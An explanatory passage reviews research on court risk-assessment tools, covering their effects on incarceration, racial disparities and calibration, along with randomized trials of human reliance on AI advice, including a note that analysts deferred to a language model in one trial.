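In their 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Their pooled odds ratio for incarceration, 0.63, would reduce an incarceration rate of 40 percent to about 30 percent. The Virginia study, which has a stronger design, found no reduction close to that size. Estimates from weaker studies may include the effects of other reforms that courts made at the same time as they adopted the tool.

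Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent's 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools affected racial groups differently, but it also found few high-quality studies, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance. Similarly, few of the studies covered in reviews of the tools' accuracy check whether, for example, 10 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 10 percent go on to reoffend.

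Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges do not seem to rely on them too much. Their review covers mostly US courts and leaves out software that drafts documents. Their conclusion about over-reliance should not be extended to language models, because analysts often deferred to one in Anthropic's trial.

Randomized trials are more common outside the courts, but most take place in artificial conditions. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 206 used laboratory tasks or hypothetical cases. They used an AI tool to find and screen the papers, and one person checked the results, so some counts may be slightly off. In the median trial, each participant made 28 decisions, about as many as a Pakistani trial judge makes in a week.
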